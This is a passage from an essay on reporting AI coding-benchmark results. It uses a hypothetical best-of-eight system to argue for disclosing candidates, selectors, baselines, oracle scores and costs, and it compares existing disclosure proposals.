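| Discarded runs | One selection run over the same candidates, with an earlier Osprey prompt: 59.4% |
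| Cost per task | $0.32 for Wren's attempts and $0.14 for selection; $0.46 in total |
| Wren's pass@1 | 48.0% |
| Random baseline | 48.0% |
| Best@8 | 61.2% |
| Oracle pass@8 | 70.0% |
| Osprey alone, one attempt | 66.0%, at $0.60 per task |
| Logs | All 4,000 patches and trajectories, and every call to Osprey |

A leaderboard could fit the essentials on one line:

> Harrier (Wren-30B 1.2 writes 8, Osprey 2 chooses): 61.2% Best@8; 48.0% pass@1; $0.46 per task

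A misleading headline could use the same record:

> Open 30B model fixes 61% of bugs, within five points of Osprey, for 4 cents a try

Wren wrote all the patches, but the 61% success rate, 4.8 points below Osprey's, takes eight attempts and a call to Osprey to choose among them. The 4-cent cost covers only one attempt by Wren, which has a 48% success rate.

A programmer who downloads Wren should expect a score of 48%. A safety evaluator would look at the 70% score, since an attacker who can test every attempt doesn't need Osprey to choose among them.

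On 10,000 tasks, Harrier would save the company $1,400 compared with Osprey but solve 480 fewer. That's a saving of about $2.90 per extra failure, so Harrier makes sense only if a failed fix costs the company less than that. The engineer's time to deal with one would almost certainly cost more.

The record also shows that Harrier's developer changed Osprey's prompt after scoring the first version on the same 500 tasks, then reported the better result. The reported 61.2% is therefore probably a little high, though the two results differ by only nine tasks.

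### What existing proposals cover

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026, forthcoming in *Communications of the ACM*) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the maintainers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would publish a second score for that part.

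Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE but disclosed nothing about its contents or how they were checked.

Readers need both the proposed audit trail, which covers the benchmark, and the minimum record, which covers the system being scored. A score could meet all of Ganhotra's requirements and still come from 16 attempts and an unnamed selector. Harrier's record could be complete even if the result came from broken tests.

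Epoch AI avoids most questions about selection by running the models itself. Its SWE-bench Verified page describes a simple loop with a shell and file-editing tools, no internet access, and a limit of 2 million uncached tokens per task. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the others don't run reliably on its servers. Readers can see the full prompt in a log viewer.

Epoch AI also numbers each version of its setup. In February 2026 it upgraded the harness, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models and omits the older results from its default chart. Without the version number, a reader could have mistaken the upgrade for progress in the models. The results include runs in Claude Code and Codex, so a reader still has to check which harness produced each one.

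In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a "Harness Card" that covers an agent's limits, tools, context, retries, delegation to other agents, logs and final checks. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

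That comparison favours the harness, because Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal coding scores and deliberately made one harness basic. They also count six cases in which two models swap rank when the harness changes, but three of these depend on a half-point lead, or one success in 200 attempts. Still, every model gained at least 8.5 points, which is enough to support their case for disclosure. A selector can be part of a harness, but the card has no field for the number of candidates, the selector's version or the cost.

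Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi started their project after trying to work out why two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. Their run record comes closest to covering selection. It includes cost, the run date and how the system combined several attempts, with "best-of-n against a verifier" as one of the options. But their sample form has space for only one model and a number of passes, and nowhere to name the verifier.

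In a review of twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, the eight agent papers averaged 0.38 for disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the four papers on older, simpler benchmarks. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models. The averages are only a rough guide, because one person scored the papers in a single pass and papers that introduce benchmarks aren't the same as leaderboard entries.

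*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) offers a shared file format and a public database for existing results. The format records who ran a test, the model and the sampling settings, and it can hold full agent transcripts. It works best for a single model, and its developers acknowledge that it only partly supports systems with several agents. Harrier's entry would probably have to describe Osprey in the space for additional details.

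| Proposal or practice | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ganhotra | Faults in the benchmark, leaks, uncertainty | Everything about who wrote and chose the patches |
| Epoch AI's SWE-bench runs | Model, harness version, token limits, logs | Cost per task; most selection fields don't apply |
| Zhang and colleagues | Retries, delegation, patch checks, logs | Number of candidates, selector's version, cost, baseline and oracle |
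| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Model, run date, number of attempts, selection rule, cost | Selector's identity and what it sees, baseline and oracle, candidate logs |
| Batzner and colleagues | One model, sampling settings, optional transcripts | Roles of other models, baseline and oracle |
| International Network | Model version, discarded settings, scoring method, logs | Roles of several models, baseline and oracle, total cost |

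The International Network's guidance formally excludes agent evaluations, although it says many of the practices apply to them. NIST has a broader draft of voluntary practices that includes agent systems. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which lists procurement specialists among the people whose comments NIST wanted.

None of the six proposals requires reporting all three of a random baseline, an oracle score and the strongest model's own result. Most of them are meant to describe a single agent's run, and these scores are needed only when a system chooses among several runs.

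### Objections to disclosure

Readers need the record to state the selector's class, such as the generator itself, another general-purpose model, a specially trained scoring model, or a fixed rule like voting. They don't need the selector's prompt, which companies may object to disclosing as a trade secret because it can take months to develop and a competitor could copy it in minutes. For Claude 4, Anthropic disclosed roughly the selector's class but not the number of attempts, which would have revealed very little to competitors.

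A company that keeps even the identities of its models secret, as Sakana AI does, could give the full record to the leaderboard's operator in confidence. ISED describes a similar arrangement for safety-sensitive details, with different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies and developers. Because the best worker's exact score might reveal which model it is, the operator could publish only whether the system beat that worker by more than the margin of error.

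Harrier's developer already has all 4,000 patches, so computing the baseline and oracle score requires more test runs but no more model calls. The developer should run those tests only after Osprey's choices are final, so that the results can't influence the choices.

Running Osprey alone on all 500 tasks would cost $300, more than the $230 for Harrier's own run. A random sample of 100 tasks would cost $60, but Osprey's score would then have a margin of error of about nine points. That would reveal a large gap, but probably not one of 4.8 points. A developer who can't afford more could use a published Osprey score from the same harness and label it as borrowed.

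Academic groups can often afford the expense. Zhang and colleagues report that the final runs in their three-by-three experiment cost $215.79. Cost is a stronger objection for the most expensive models. Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting averaged $44.70 a task on one benchmark, and at that rate 100 tasks would cost $4,470.

Developers can also argue that only the system's score matters because customers buy systems. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment, where a better harness is a real improvement, but argue that a comparison of models has to isolate the model's contribution. Leaderboards can serve both purposes with a model track, which would give every model the same harness and one attempt, and a system track, which would allow any combination and show its total cost. Harrier's 61.2% would appear on the system track and Wren's 48.0% on the model track.

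SWE-bench already separates its entries in roughly this way. Writing "61.2% Best@8" instead of "61.2%" would help preserve the distinction when someone copies a score.

Enforcement is the hardest problem, partly because people leave optional fields blank. Batzner and colleagues found that only 23% of records gave the sampling temperature, averaged across the 31 result formats in their database. If so many records lack a basic setting, developers are unlikely to volunteer a list of discarded runs.

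Software can fill in much of the record. For two open-source agents, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines that save a record at the end of every run. They suggest that leaderboards accept these files and show which fields each entrant has completed. Their audit of twelve papers found omissions but no false statements, so better forms might fix much of the problem, though perhaps less of it for commercial entries, where a company has more to gain from a flattering score.

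Leaderboards could still accept incomplete entries, as long as they show what is missing. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, which presents the Evaluation Cards project, treats "every absent field as a claim not made". By that rule, a blank candidates field would mean that the developer hasn't claimed to have used only one attempt.

A false record is harder to catch. For open models, the operator could rerun a few tasks and compare token use, since eight attempts should take roughly eight times as many tokens as one. A closed service could make several attempts per request and set any price, so the operator can't reliably detect this from outside. Closed services therefore belong on the system track unless their developers state, under the company's name, that one model made one attempt.
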